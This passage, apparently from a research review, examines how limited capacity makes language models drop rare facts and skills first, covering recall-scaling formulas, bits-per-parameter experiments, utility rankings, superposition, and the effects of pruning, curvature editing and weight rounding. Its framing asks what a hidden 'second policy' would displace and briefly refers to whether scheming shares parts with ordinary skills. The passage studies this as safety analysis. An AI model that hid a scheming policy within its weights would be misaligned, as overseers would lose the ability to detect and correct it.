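The two coefficients also give an exchange rate between size and frequency. A model about twice as large should recall a topic as well as the smaller model recalls one that is ten times as common. But the benefit of extra size depends on where a topic sits on the curve. Here are the formula's predictions for four sizes, of which the last two lie beyond the models it was fitted to:

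| Parameters | Climate change | School dropout prevention in rural areas |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 80 billion | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| 800 billion | 0.87 | 0.45 |
| 8,000 billion | 0.97 | 0.78 |

Going from 8 to 80 billion parameters helps the common topic far more than the rare one. From 80 to 800 billion, the gains are about equal, and after that the rare topic gains more. This may explain an apparent conflict in the literature. Badhe and colleagues write that gains from scaling tend to concentrate on high-frequency facts, and the large gap between BLOOM models on common questions fits that description. The formula predicts the same pattern for small models and the opposite for very large ones. If the formula is right, a small model that loses capacity would lose fairly common facts, while a large one would mostly lose rare ones.

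A separate analysis of correctly recalled references gives more direct evidence that larger models recall rarer facts. The median paper that Llama 3.1 8B recalled had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version.

The formula leaves much of the variation unexplained (R² = 0.60), and training can matter as much as size. Llama 3.1 8B had an average quality of 0.32, while Qwen3 8B, with its reasoning mode off, averaged 0.05. A topic with more publications also offers more papers to recall, so S reflects the number of facts as well as how often each one appeared in training. When extrapolated to larger models, the formula may overestimate quality on rare topics. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a mixture-of-experts model with 1,600 billion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change, close to the predicted 0.91, but only 0.43 on the rural dropout topic, against a prediction of 0.56.

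The newer results support Kandpal and colleagues' main finding, that recall depends on both size and frequency, but their figure of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ parameters looks far too high. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters, or 5 × 10¹³, to reach a quality of 0.90 on their rarest topic. (The rounded coefficients above give about 33 trillion.) Listing references is a different task from answering quiz questions, so this isn't a direct test. The S-shaped curve suggests that the earlier figure was too high because a straight line fitted near the flat bottom of the curve, where accuracy is still low, underestimates how quickly accuracy rises later.

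Smith and colleagues attribute the curve to interference between facts that share parameters. "Why limited capacity drops rare and complex patterns first" discusses this idea.

### What improves late in training

If training picks up common knowledge first, the last part of a training run should show what a model learns at the margin. In *What Improves During Pretraining?*, Su, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this with eight small models that differ only in the year of their web text, from 2017 to 2024. For each of 16,239 multiple-choice questions, they divided the standard deviation of the eight models' losses on the question and its correct answer by the mean loss. A high score means the loss depends heavily on which year's web pages a model was trained on. They then tracked how six other models, with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters, learned to answer the questions.

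Early in training, the models answered high-scoring and low-scoring questions about equally well. Later, accuracy on the high-scoring questions grew faster, and by the end it was 7.3 points higher than on the low-scoring ones, on a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 100.

The score measures variation between years, so the high-scoring questions are not necessarily about rare facts. A rare fact that turns up equally often every year would score low. Much of the gap reflects how hard the questions were. It shrank to 3.7 points when Su and colleagues controlled for the average loss, and to 1.4 when they also controlled for how well the eight yearly models could answer the questions. The faster improvement late in training was not statistically significant when they averaged the results within the four model families.

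The gap held up best on ARC (school science questions) and MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), where it was still 6.9 points after controlling for average loss. One of the high-scoring questions asks when a meteoroid becomes a meteorite (when it hits the surface of a planet). This fact is not obscure, and developers routinely test their models on MMLU, so they would notice the loss of some of what models learn late. However, the order of learning is again only indirect evidence about displacement.

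### How many bits a parameter can hold

Storing facts uses up a model's capacity, which two well-known experiments have measured. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) estimated that a model can store about 2 bits of information per parameter. They trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on biographies of invented people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. Because these details were random, they could calculate how much information each biography contained, about 48 bits excluding the name.

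They then measured the loss only on the names and details, ignoring the words around them. If a detail is one of D equally likely options, a model that predicts it with a loss of ℓ nats has stored

log₂ D − ℓ/ln 2 bits

about it. A model that merely guesses has a loss of ln D and has stored nothing, while a model with zero loss has stored all log₂ D bits. By the same reasoning, raising the probability of the brass band's founding year from 0.01 to 0.5 takes log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, that is roughly three parameters' worth.

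The 2-bit figure requires about 1,000 exposures to each fact. With 100 exposures, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. When seven eighths of the training tokens were junk, models stored about 20 times less of the useful information after 100 exposures than models trained without junk. Even after 1,000 exposures, they stored 1.3 times less than the junk-free models had stored after 100. Marking the useful text with a special token at the start reduced the 20-fold loss to a twofold one. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits had almost no effect. "Whether anyone would notice the cost" covers recall at lower precision.

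In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) got a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter, by training small models on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so every token carried 11 bits. They measured memorisation as the number of bits by which the trained model shortened a description of the strings. As they added more strings, this total rose and then levelled off, and they took the plateau as the model's capacity.

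The two experiments measured different things, although Morris and colleagues present their figure as a slightly larger estimate than the earlier one. Random strings contain nothing to learn except the strings themselves, and every memorised token counted towards the total. The biography models also had to learn English sentences and connect each name to its details across many wordings, but only the names and details counted. Allen-Zhu and Li confirmed that further training on questions and answers could draw this information out, whereas a memorised string may be useful only for continuing that string.

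Neither figure measures how much capacity a model trained on web text devotes to facts. Morris and colleagues also trained models on real text, and as the text outgrew a model's capacity, the model retained less about particular passages and relied more on general patterns. Their measure of memorisation doesn't isolate factual knowledge either, because a fact repeated across many documents could count as a general pattern.

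How often a fact appears in training matters more for displacement than the exact number of bits. A fact that appears ten times in a web-scale training run is far below the 100 exposures at which storage had already halved. Many of the rarest facts may therefore be missing because the model saw them too few times, and a second policy could not displace those. It would have to take its space from facts the model did learn, or from something other than facts.

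### From recalled facts to lower loss

Larger models recall more rare facts, but those facts may not account for most of their advantage in loss. A quiz counts each question once, while the loss counts a fact every time it occurs in the text.

Let f be the fraction of all tokens at which a larger model supplies a fact that a smaller one lacks. If the larger model gives the right token a probability of 0.5 and the smaller one gives it 0.01, as in the brass-band example, the larger model's loss is 3.91 nats lower on each of these tokens. These facts therefore lower its average loss over all tokens by 3.91 × f nats.

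On the figures in the previous section, OLMo-2 7B has a loss about 0.23 nats lower than OLMo-2 1B. New facts would account for about 2% of that difference if f were 0.1%, 17% if f were 1%, and practically all of it if f were 6%. The quiz results are consistent with any of these values, and none of the studies of recall above measures f.

The larger model has enough extra capacity for facts to account for all of its improvement, but the storage estimates don't show that they do. At 2 bits per parameter, the extra 6 billion parameters could hold about 2 billion facts the size of the band's founding year. If each occurred only once in 10 billion tokens, together they would still make up 20% of the text, more than enough to explain the entire difference. But the larger model may have used most of its extra capacity for grammar, reasoning or making better use of context.

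Accuracy and loss can also change separately for a single fact. Raising the probability of the correct year from 0.01 to 0.3 removes 3.4 nats, but the model may still answer wrongly because another year has a higher probability. Raising it further to 0.5 removes only 0.5 nats but could make the answer right. Most of the improvement in loss can therefore come before any improvement in the quiz score. Similarly, a model that lost a little capacity might keep all its right answers but assign them lower probabilities.

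Allen-Zhu and Li point out that the average loss over all words is a poor measure of knowledge, so they added up the loss on the words that carry facts. Researchers could estimate f by applying the same method to ordinary web text and comparing the losses of a small and a large model on the tokens that state facts.

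## Why limited capacity drops rare and complex patterns first

Limited capacity alone doesn't explain why smaller models lack the rarer facts, because a small model could instead store a random selection of facts or a blurred version of all of them. Huang and colleagues asked which patterns only a larger model learns. They began with an artificial problem simple enough to solve exactly, then trained language models to see whether the answer held for them too.

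### Ranking features by utility

The artificial problem is a mixture of K tasks, with task k making up a fraction πₖ of the training examples. In each example, the network receives a list of random numbers and has to output several target values. Each target depends on one weighted sum of the inputs, called a feature. Feature j of task k has a weight λₖⱼ, equal to the average squared error from ignoring it. The features don't overlap, so knowing one gives no information about another.

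A shared encoder compresses the inputs into N numbers, and a separate decoder for each task turns those numbers into the task's outputs. The choice of decoder is always given, and only the encoder's width, N, is limited.

Let cₖⱼ be the fraction of a feature that survives the compression, from 0 to 1. The error on that feature is λₖⱼ(1 − cₖⱼ), so the average loss over the mixture is

L = Σ πₖ λₖⱼ (1 − cₖⱼ)

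where the sum runs over all features of all tasks. An encoder of width N can preserve N whole features or the equivalent in parts, so the values of c add up to at most N. The loss is lowest when c is 1 for the N features with the largest

uₖⱼ = πₖ λₖⱼ

and 0 for all others, because moving any part of c from a feature with a lower u to one with a higher u reduces the loss. Huang and colleagues call u the feature's utility. It is the frequency of the task multiplied by the feature's weight within the task, and the loss that remains is the sum of the utilities of the missing features.

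Suppose a common task makes up 80% of the examples and a rare one 20%, and each has three features with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The utilities are:

| Feature | Common task | Rare task |
|---|---|---|
| Main | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| Second | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Third | 0.08 | 0.02 |

An encoder of width 3 keeps two features of the common task and the main feature of the rare one, which leaves a loss of 0.14. At width 4, it would add the common task's third feature before anything more from the rare task. A slightly larger network can therefore use its extra capacity to refine a common pattern.

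Now suppose the rare task is more complex, with its weight spread over ten features of 0.1 each. Its frequency is still 20%, so each feature has a utility of only 0.02. The encoder fills all three places with features of the common task and learns nothing about the rare one.

Huang and colleagues checked the ranking by training networks of different widths on 32 tasks. In the simplest version, each task had a single feature, and a network of width N learned the N most frequent tasks, almost exactly as predicted. Tasks that ranked too low stayed unlearned even after a million steps, ten times the usual number. Even a narrow network could have learned any of the tasks on its own, so difficulty was not the reason.

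They also varied complexity, measured by how many features account for 90% of a task's signal. In the widest range, the most frequent task needed two features and the rarest needed twelve. Frequency alone no longer predicted the order of learning, because the third feature of the most complex task had a higher utility than some lesser features of more frequent tasks. Utility still predicted the losses well. Unlike in the example above, every task's main feature had the same weight in these runs, so a complex task had more to learn in total. A network that was too narrow could learn the main features of such a task without the rest, so limited capacity can leave a complex skill either partly learned or missing.

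### How common examples overwrite rare ones

The ranking describes the best possible encoder, but training has to find that encoder one batch at a time. Hundreds of batches may pass between two examples of a rare task, and each batch changes the same parameters.

The size of these changes depends on how much the network still has to learn about the common tasks. A gradient gives the direction and strength of the adjustment that training makes to the parameters. Huang and colleagues prove that the strength of the common tasks' combined gradient is at most

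2 √(u₁ δ)

where u₁ is the utility of the most useful common feature and δ is the loss that remains on the common tasks, weighted by their frequencies. If δ falls by a factor of 100, the upper limit falls by a factor of 10. Once a network has learned a common task completely, further examples of it leave the encoder alone, however many there are.

A network with a single neuron shows what happens when there isn't enough room. The neuron can point towards a common feature, towards a rare one, or somewhere in between. Let θ be its angle away from the common feature. Each common example reduces a small angle by a factor of about 1 − 2η, where η is the size of the training step, so after G common examples the angle is

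θ_G ≈ θ₀ e^(−2ηG)

With η = 0.01, about 82% of what a rare example added remains after 10 common examples, and about 14% after 100. A second neuron removes the conflict because each neuron can learn a different feature, after which the common examples have no error left to correct.

A rare feature can keep its place if its utility is higher than that of the weakest common feature in the encoder. Suppose the encoder holds the N most useful common features, and let μ_N be the lowest utility among them. If the direction that stores this weakest feature turns by an angle θ towards the rare feature, the loss changes by

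(μ_N − πᵣλᵣ) sin²θ

where πᵣλᵣ is the rare feature's utility. If πᵣλᵣ is larger than μ_N, every small turn lowers the loss, so training can complete the replacement. If it is smaller, examples of the rare task move the encoder a little and the common examples move it back. In the example above, an encoder of width 3 that has learned only the common task has a weakest feature with a utility of 0.08. The simple rare task's main feature, at 0.14, replaces it, but none of the complex task's features, at 0.02, can do so. Greater width helps because it lowers μ_N.

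Utility depends on how often a task appears but not on how its appearances are spaced. To test the effect of spacing, Huang and colleagues withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then put all the missing examples into one batch, keeping its overall frequency the same. In narrow networks, the trace of the rare task rose after each batch and faded almost to nothing before the next, while wide networks kept enough of it to build on. The ranking therefore works best for patterns spread evenly through the training data, and it may overestimate how well a small model learns something that appears in widely spaced bursts.

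### Rare tasks in language models

For a more realistic test, Huang and colleagues used the open OLMo design to train language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They added two artificial tasks that were unlikely to occur in that text, so they could control exactly how often each task appeared.

Each of 100 randomly chosen tokens has a hidden value from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, a label after two of these tokens shows whether the first has the lower value. In the modular addition task, the label is the token whose value is the sum of the other two, minus 100 if the sum is 100 or more. Each task has 10,000 possible pairs. Half of them went into the training text and the rest served as a test, so a model could do well on the test only by learning the rule.

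The frequency ranged from about 1,000 examples per batch to one every ten batches. At one example per batch, each training pair would appear about ten times in a full run of 50,000 batches. Larger models learned the tasks at much lower frequencies than smaller ones did. On modular addition, only the larger models trained at higher frequencies went from memorising the training pairs to solving new ones.

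The comparison task also gives evidence that limited capacity, and not just slow learning, held the smaller models back. With roughly 10 to 100 examples per batch, models of different sizes had about the same loss on the task whenever they had the same loss on ordinary text. At one example per batch, the smaller models fell behind one after another, and their losses on the task levelled off at different values. Spacing affected the loss on the task too. It was higher with the widest gaps tested, where 100 examples came at once every 100 batches, than with an even spread.

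Huang and colleagues then looked for interference inside the models. For the neurons most involved in the comparison task, they calculated the direction in which the task as a whole would change them. They compared this direction with the gradient from ordinary text using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The average similarity was 0.10 (spread 0.09) in the 20-million-parameter model and almost exactly zero (spread 0.02) in the 1-billion-parameter model. In batches that contained the task, the larger model's full gradient pointed slightly in the task's direction, with a similarity of 0.08.

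These figures show that ordinary text and the rare task affected the same neurons in the small model in overlapping ways. They are weaker evidence that one erased the other, because a positive similarity means that ordinary text pushed in the task's direction on average. The wide spread is stronger evidence, because it means the push varied greatly from batch to batch. Some of the difference between the models arises because random directions overlap more in fewer dimensions, and the small model's internal vectors have 192 dimensions, while the larger model's have 2,048.

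Huang and colleagues present the theory as one part of the explanation for why larger models learn more, alongside what a network can represent and how efficiently it uses data. They did not test models above 4 billion parameters or models trained for unusually long. In the language models, they varied only frequency, because the complexity of a natural task is hard to define. The evidence on complexity therefore comes only from the artificial problem.

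The rare items in these experiments were general skills. A model that had learned the comparison task could order pairs it had never seen, apparently because it had retained individual cases until they added up to a rule. A real-world equivalent might be converting dates between two calendars or writing in a little-used programming language. If such skills rank as low in usefulness as rare facts, a model that loses capacity could lose either, which weakens the inference that the least useful features are obscure facts.

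### When facts compete with ordinary text

The same reasoning gives a threshold for storing a single fact. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, treat a trained model as the best possible use of a capacity of M bits. If a fact is relevant at a fraction f of all positions in the text, each bit stored about it lowers the average loss by f bits. Suppose the loss on the rest of the text falls with capacity as A/M^α. One more bit of capacity there lowers the loss by αA/M^(α+1), so the fact is worth storing only if

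f > αA / M^(α+1)

The same replacement condition applies here to bits of capacity instead of features. As the model grows, each extra bit improves predictions on the rest of the text by less, so the threshold falls.

Gu and colleagues tested this by mixing invented biographies, like those Allen-Zhu and Li used, into web text. In one run, 320,000 biographies made up 20% of the training tokens for a 70-million-parameter model. After 512 billion tokens, each biography had appeared about 3,000 times, roughly three times as often as Allen-Zhu and Li's models had needed, but the model could reproduce almost nothing from them.

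If each biography contains about 48 bits, as in the earlier experiments, the whole set needs about 15 million bits, roughly a ninth of what the model could hold at 2 bits per parameter, so the model had room for all of them. The theory's explanation for the poor recall is that using the same capacity for web text lowered the loss more. Recall began to improve steadily once the biographies made up more than 30% of the tokens.

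Removing facts could even increase the number that a model learned. A 410-million-parameter model recalled almost none of 1.28 million biographies. When Gu and colleagues removed 44% of them and repeated the rest more often to keep the biographies' share of the text the same, the model recalled about 40% of the original set. When they removed only 37.5%, recall was still close to zero. Whether a model stores a fact therefore depends on the fact's frequency relative to everything else in the text as well as on the number of exposures, and a model can lack a fact that it has seen thousands of times.

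When biographies varied in frequency, the threshold was proportional to M^-1.15, close to the predicted M^-1.28. Doubling the model's size therefore lowered the threshold by a factor of about 2.2. The benefit was much larger in Smith and colleagues' formula for scholarly references, where doubling the size made up for a tenfold difference in the number of publications on a topic. However, a topic with ten times as many publications doesn't necessarily have ten times as many mentions of each one.

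Gu and colleagues saw the same sudden improvement when they replaced the biographies with worked examples of calculating the slope between two points. As with the OLMo tasks, the threshold applied to a skill as well as to facts.

### The quantization model

An earlier theory starts from the observation that loss falls smoothly as models grow. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that models learn discrete pieces, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact, an algorithm or some other basic skill, and a model either has it or doesn't. In this theory, models learn quanta in order of how much they lower the loss.

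Suppose that the quantum ranked k is useful on a fraction of examples proportional to k^−(α+1), and that each quantum lowers the loss by the same amount whenever it is useful. A model with the first n quanta is missing all the later ones, so its reducible loss is proportional to

Σ_{k>n} k^−(α+1) ≈ n^−α / α

If each quantum takes up C parameters, a model with N parameters has room for n = N/C of them, and its reducible loss is proportional to N^−α. This has the same form as the capacity term in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. Each quantum lowers the loss in a small jump, and many of these jumps add up to a smooth curve.

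Michaud and colleagues built an artificial dataset that works this way. It has 500 subtasks, and each subtask is to determine whether the number of ones in three particular positions of a 100-digit binary string is odd or even. As the networks grew, they went abruptly from failing a subtask to solving it, roughly in order from the most frequent subtask to the least, while the average loss fell smoothly. The order was noisier when the researchers varied the size of the network rather than the amount of data, perhaps because a network's random starting point influences which subtasks it learns. Two models of the same size might therefore fail to learn somewhat different patterns.

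The evidence from real language models is less clear. In the Pythia family, loss fell with model size at an exponent of about 0.083, so the theory predicts that the quanta's frequency falls with rank at an exponent of −1.083. To estimate the real distribution, Michaud and colleagues grouped 10,000 correctly predicted tokens by the parameters each prediction depended on. Group sizes fell with rank at an exponent of about −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. That agrees with the prediction, but it agrees equally well with the −1.34 implied by Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent of 0.34. The groups also came from the smallest Pythia model, so they provide little evidence about what only larger models learn.

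Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. On most tokens, the loss improved at several model sizes instead of dropping once. They suggest that several quanta contribute to each prediction, but acknowledge that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. Wang and colleagues later found that single drops were typical. Their study is better evidence on this point because it used many more training runs, but neither study identifies the mechanisms behind the drops.

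The basic model assumes that every quantum needs the same capacity, so complexity has no effect. If quantum k instead needs Cₖ parameters, a model with limited capacity should rank quanta by utility divided by Cₖ. A skill that is five times as useful as a fact but needs ten times as many parameters would rank below it. A large, rarely used skill could therefore be among the first to be dropped, even if it is more useful than any single fact.

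*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the theory to models trained on limited text, where parameters and unique data jointly limit how many quanta a model learns. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the theory predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how quickly the loss falls with more training steps. The ranking may therefore be a better guide to what a model of a given size can hold than to how fast it learns.

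### Blurring instead of dropping

A model with limited capacity could also store everything less accurately. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) analyses a case in which this happens. A bigram model predicts the next word from the current word alone. With unlimited capacity, it has a separate set of predictions for each of the d words in its vocabulary. In the paper's version, each word instead has a fixed random vector of N numbers, and the model calculates its predictions from that vector. When N is smaller than d, the words have to share parameters.

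If pᵢ is the frequency of word i, the best such model captures a fraction

hᵢ = pᵢ / (pᵢ + ν)

of what there is to learn about the word that follows it. The constant ν takes whatever value makes these fractions add up to N. A word with a frequency of exactly ν is half captured, one that is ten times as common is 91% captured, and one that is ten times as rare is 9% captured. Rare words still suffer most, but there is no sharp boundary between what the model keeps and what it loses.

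For a vocabulary of 50,000 words that follows Zipf's law exactly and a width of 500, solving for ν gives a model that captures 99% of what follows the most common word, half of what follows the 77th, and 7% of what follows the 1,000th. About 57% of the avoidable error remains. A model that could use the same capacity to store the 500 most common words perfectly and ignore the others would have 40% left. Blurring leaves more error here because the random vectors use capacity on thousands of rare words but capture little about any of them.

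How fast the error falls with width N depends on how steeply word frequencies decline. If frequency is proportional to rank^−α with α above 1, the error from limited capacity falls as N^−(α−1). When α is 1, the error falls only logarithmically, and when α is below 1, the width has to be a sizeable fraction of the vocabulary before it helps much. Enoch and Dohmatob measured exponents of about 0.94 in two real text collections. Their predictions, which did not require assuming discrete skills, closely matched the errors of bigram models fitted to that text.

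The bigram model is far simpler than a language model. It ignores all context except the current word, uses squared error instead of the usual loss, and has fixed vectors, while a language model learns its own. The fixed vectors probably explain much of the difference from Huang and colleagues' result, since their encoder can learn to represent the most useful features separately.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) argues, however, that real language models also use superposition, which means representing more features than there are dimensions by letting their directions overlap. In the paper's toy model, when superposition is weak, the loss comes from features that the model has left out and depends on how feature frequencies are distributed. When superposition is strong, the model represents many more features, and the loss comes from interference between them. That loss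 is inversely proportional to the model's width, largely regardless of the frequencies. According to the paper, real language models have strong superposition.

If that is right, a model that lost some capacity might become slightly worse at many things instead of losing its least useful features. The total loss doesn't measure how the damage would be divided between common and rare features, so this result alone cannot rule out the ranking. The near-zero recall reported by Gu and colleagues and the plateaus in the OLMo models also show that models fail almost completely to learn some patterns. A real network may well leave some patterns out and store the others with some overlap.

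### Where real networks may depart from the ranking

The ranking theories assume that training finds a near-optimal use of the available capacity, but the experiments on spacing and random starting points show that it doesn't always. Near the threshold, where features differ little in utility, chance differences in training could determine which ones a model keeps.

These theories also treat features as independent, but real skills share parts. The utility of a feature that serves many tasks is the sum of its utilities in all of them. A feature that helps with a thousand different subjects, each making up 0.01% of the text, is useful in 10% of the text. The ability to copy an unusual name from earlier in a document is similarly widely useful, so it should rank far above knowledge about any one of the names. Sharing therefore tends to protect general skills and leave isolated facts near the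 bottom of the ranking, which supports the view that displacement would mostly remove trivia from a model.

But a rare skill can take little extra capacity if it shares parts with skills the model already has. For example, a model that already handles arithmetic and calendars may need little more to convert dates between two calendars. The section "What a second policy would displace" covers whether the same is true of scheming. On the other hand, Michaud and colleagues suggest that quanta may form a hierarchy in which some build on others. Losing one low-ranking component could then damage several skills that rely on it, and a ranking that treats features as separate would underestimate the damage.

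A feature's rank depends on the training data, not on how much people care about it. Huang and colleagues point out that developers who want a small model to learn a rare task could add more examples of it instead of building a larger model. Doing this for coding or mathematics raises the utility of those skills and pushes other features closer to the threshold. The lowest-ranked features are then the ones developers did not emphasise, which could include useful skills that nobody thought to add.

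## What models lose when capacity is taken away

One way to estimate what a second policy would displace is to take capacity away from a working model and see what it gets worse at. Researchers have deleted weights, stored them less precisely and moved factual knowledge into separate storage. If the least useful features are mostly obscure facts, a model that loses capacity should lose facts and keep its skills. The results roughly fit this prediction, with the large exception that arithmetic can suffer at least as much as factual recall.

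Deleting part of a trained network probably exaggerates the damage a second policy would do, because the rest of the network can't adjust to the loss. A second policy that developed during training would take up capacity while the rest was still adjusting.

### Finding the parts that most text doesn't need

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) wanted to stop language models from reciting their training text word for word. Their method uses curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when a weight moves away from its trained value.

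They ran about 20 million tokens of training text through a model. For each weight matrix W that they studied, they recorded the inputs a that reached it and the gradients g on its outputs. They then calculated two averages over all the text:

A = average of aaᵀ, G = average of ggᵀ

The eigenvectors of A are separate directions in the input, and each one's eigenvalue measures how strongly the text activates it. The eigenvectors of G are directions in the output, and their eigenvalues measure how sensitive the loss is to each. If vⱼ is an input direction with eigenvalue μⱼ, and uᵢ is an output direction with eigenvalue λᵢ, the matrix is a sum of components:

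W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ

Each component reads one pattern from the input and writes one pattern to the output, with strength Cᵢⱼ. The curvature along a component is approximately λᵢμⱼ, so it is high if the input pattern is common and the output pattern matters to the loss.

Each memorised passage depends sharply on a few directions, which differ from passage to passage. When the loss is averaged over millions of tokens, it is almost flat along a direction that only one passage needs, but it stays curved along a direction that many texts share. Measurements on OLMo-2 7B support this. In one late layer, memorised passages activated the lowest-ranked half of the input directions 23% more strongly than other text did, while other text activated the top tenth 26% more strongly than memorised passages did.

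Merullo and colleagues edited two matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25 of the 32-layer model. In each matrix, they kept the highest-curvature components that together made up 60% of the total curvature and set the rest to zero.

This order resembles the utility ranking in the previous section but can differ from it. Deleting a component from a fully trained network raises the loss by roughly ½λᵢμⱼCᵢⱼ², so the increase also depends on the component's strength. The edit doesn't take strength into account, so some of the deleted components may have been quite useful.

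### Facts, arithmetic and logic after the edit

These are some of the model's scores before and after the edit, in per cent:

| Test | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting training passages | 99.9 | 3.4 | 3% |
| Reciting historical quotations | 99.9 | 16.1 | 16% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 40% |
| Mathematical word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 66% |
| TriviaQA from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 | 83% |
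| Logical deduction with seven objects | 32.8 | 30.4 | 93% |
| TriviaQA with a relevant Wikipedia page | 76.0 | 72.0 | 95% |
| Science questions with a relevant fact supplied | 88.8 | 89.4 | 101% |
| True-or-false logic expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 106% |

Merullo and colleagues tried many combinations of layers and thresholds to find one that suppressed recitation without doing too much harm to the model overall. They did not select for the other differences, so these are more informative than the collapse of recitation. Answering trivia from memory suffered much more than answering with the source at hand, as we would expect if the deleted components held specific facts.

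Accuracy also seems to have fallen more on rarer facts. Merullo and colleagues tested the model on 26 relations, such as which city is a country's largest. Accuracy on the most common relations hardly changed, while accuracy on who runs a company fell by 78% of its original value. Their ranking of relations by frequency is approximate, because they took it from an earlier OLMo model and from a related measure of how that model represents each relation.

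Arithmetic is the main evidence that a model would lose more than obscure facts. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original and correctly reached 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Its score on counting objects fell from 62.4% to 39.6%. On a harder exam, its mathematics score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its computer science score stayed at about 26%.

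Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may have memorised many individual sums, much as it memorises facts, or it may calculate with precise machinery that it rarely uses for other text. They can't tell which is right. Either explanation would put arithmetic low in a ranking based on average text, so a second policy that took capacity from the bottom of that ranking would risk damaging a skill that developers routinely test.

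The evidence that logic survives is good, but slightly weaker than it looks from the average score. On tests of tracking three, five or seven shuffled objects, the original model scored 35%, 20% and 15%, about the same as guessing, so its scores had almost no room to fall. The edit also left the attention layers and most of the network unchanged, so it could hardly have harmed reasoning that depends on those parts.

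### How much the edit cost in loss

The edit raised the 7B model's perplexity on a sample of held-out text from 19.04 to 22.84, an increase of 0.18 nats in the loss. The unedited OLMo-2 1B has a perplexity of 23.19 in the same comparison, so by this measure the 7B model lost more than 90% of its advantage over the 1B model.

The six edited matrices contain less than 4% of the 7B model's parameters. According to Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a model of this size trained from the start with 4% fewer parameters would have a loss only about 0.002 nats higher. The edit raised the loss by dozens of times that amount, though the comparison is rough because the formula comes from other models and other text. Training a smaller model from the start could have stored arithmetic in other parameters and left out something less useful. The edit therefore shows which abilities depend on the deleted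 components, not which ones a slightly smaller model would lack.

Models with nearly the same loss can have very different weaknesses, depending on how capacity was removed. Balanced Subnet, a second editing method, trains a mask that switches off individual weights to raise the loss on memorised passages while keeping it low on other text. It raised perplexity slightly more than the first method, to 23.59, yet the TriviaQA score fell by only 1.4 points and the GSM8K score by 6.5. However, accuracy at sorting words fell from 13.6% to 0.4%, and the model often produced nonsense when given a memorised passage.

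### Pruning

Pruning deletes weights or whole layers so that a model takes less compute to run. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Sara Hooker and colleagues pruned image classifiers and found that overall accuracy hardly changed, but the models did disproportionately worse on a small group of images, many of them unusual or mislabelled. Tian Jin and colleagues pruned language models in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (2023). Recall of facts from pretraining deteriorated once they had removed more than about 30% of the weights, but the models could still use information in the prompt after losing 60% to 70%.

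More recent work seems to agree. Sengupta, Chaudhary and Chakraborty (2025), in *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models*, pruned ten models with 1.3 to 30 billion parameters and fitted the results with

score after pruning = score before × P₀(1 − r)^α

where r is the fraction removed. A larger α means a faster decline. They found an α of 0.22 for reasoning and 2.42 for question answering, with P₀ at 0.95 and 1.45. At 50% pruning, the formula gives a model 82% of its original reasoning score but only 27% of its question-answering score. Sengupta and colleagues infer that pruning harms the retrieval of specific linguistic information more than it harms logical problem-solving.

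The tests don't support that conclusion well. The only question-answering test, CoQA, supplies the passage that contains the answer, so a low score shows poor reading rather than missing facts. The reasoning tests are all multiple-choice. Some have two options and the rest usually have four, so guessing would give an average score of about 35%. For the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, which scores 67% before pruning, the formula predicts 38% after 90% of the model is removed. Reasoning appears to decline slowly partly because the score can't fall much below the guessing rate. If we count only accuracy above guessing, the model keeps about 60% of its reasoning score at 50% pruning, not 82%.

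Sengupta and colleagues also found that a pruned model recovers some of what it lost if training continues. On language modelling tests, the further training lowered α from 0.73 to 0.47. Part of the original damage therefore came from poorly adjusted weights, which training could correct, rather than from a lack of capacity.

### Rounding the weights

Quantization keeps every weight but stores it with fewer bits. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026) examines how this affects a model's recall of individual facts. In its experiments, rounding from 16 bits to 4 usually moved the right answer down the model's list of likely tokens but left it near the top, often among the first five. With 2 bits, the right answer fell thousands of places, accuracy dropped to zero, and the model mostly produced very common words such as "the".

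The 4-bit result looks more like features becoming less precise than features disappearing. The 2-bit result is little help in working out which features a model loses first, because a model that can only produce "the" has lost both its skills and its facts.

*Linger and Lose* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) measured how much knowledge a model keeps when its weights are rounded to lower precision, using invented biographies like those in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments. A model of about 25 million parameters, trained at 16-bit precision, stored 1.72 bits of knowledge per parameter. Rounding its weights to 8 bits preserved almost all of this. Rounding to 4 bits left between 0.12 and 0.17 bits of knowledge per parameter, depending on the rounding method, and rounding to 3 bits left no measurable knowledge.

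This was a severe test, because the biographies contained more information than the model could hold. A network with spare capacity might tolerate rounding better. The measure also gives a score of zero whenever the model's total loss on the facts is at least as high as a random guesser's. A model could therefore score zero while still being right about some people, if it was confidently wrong about others.

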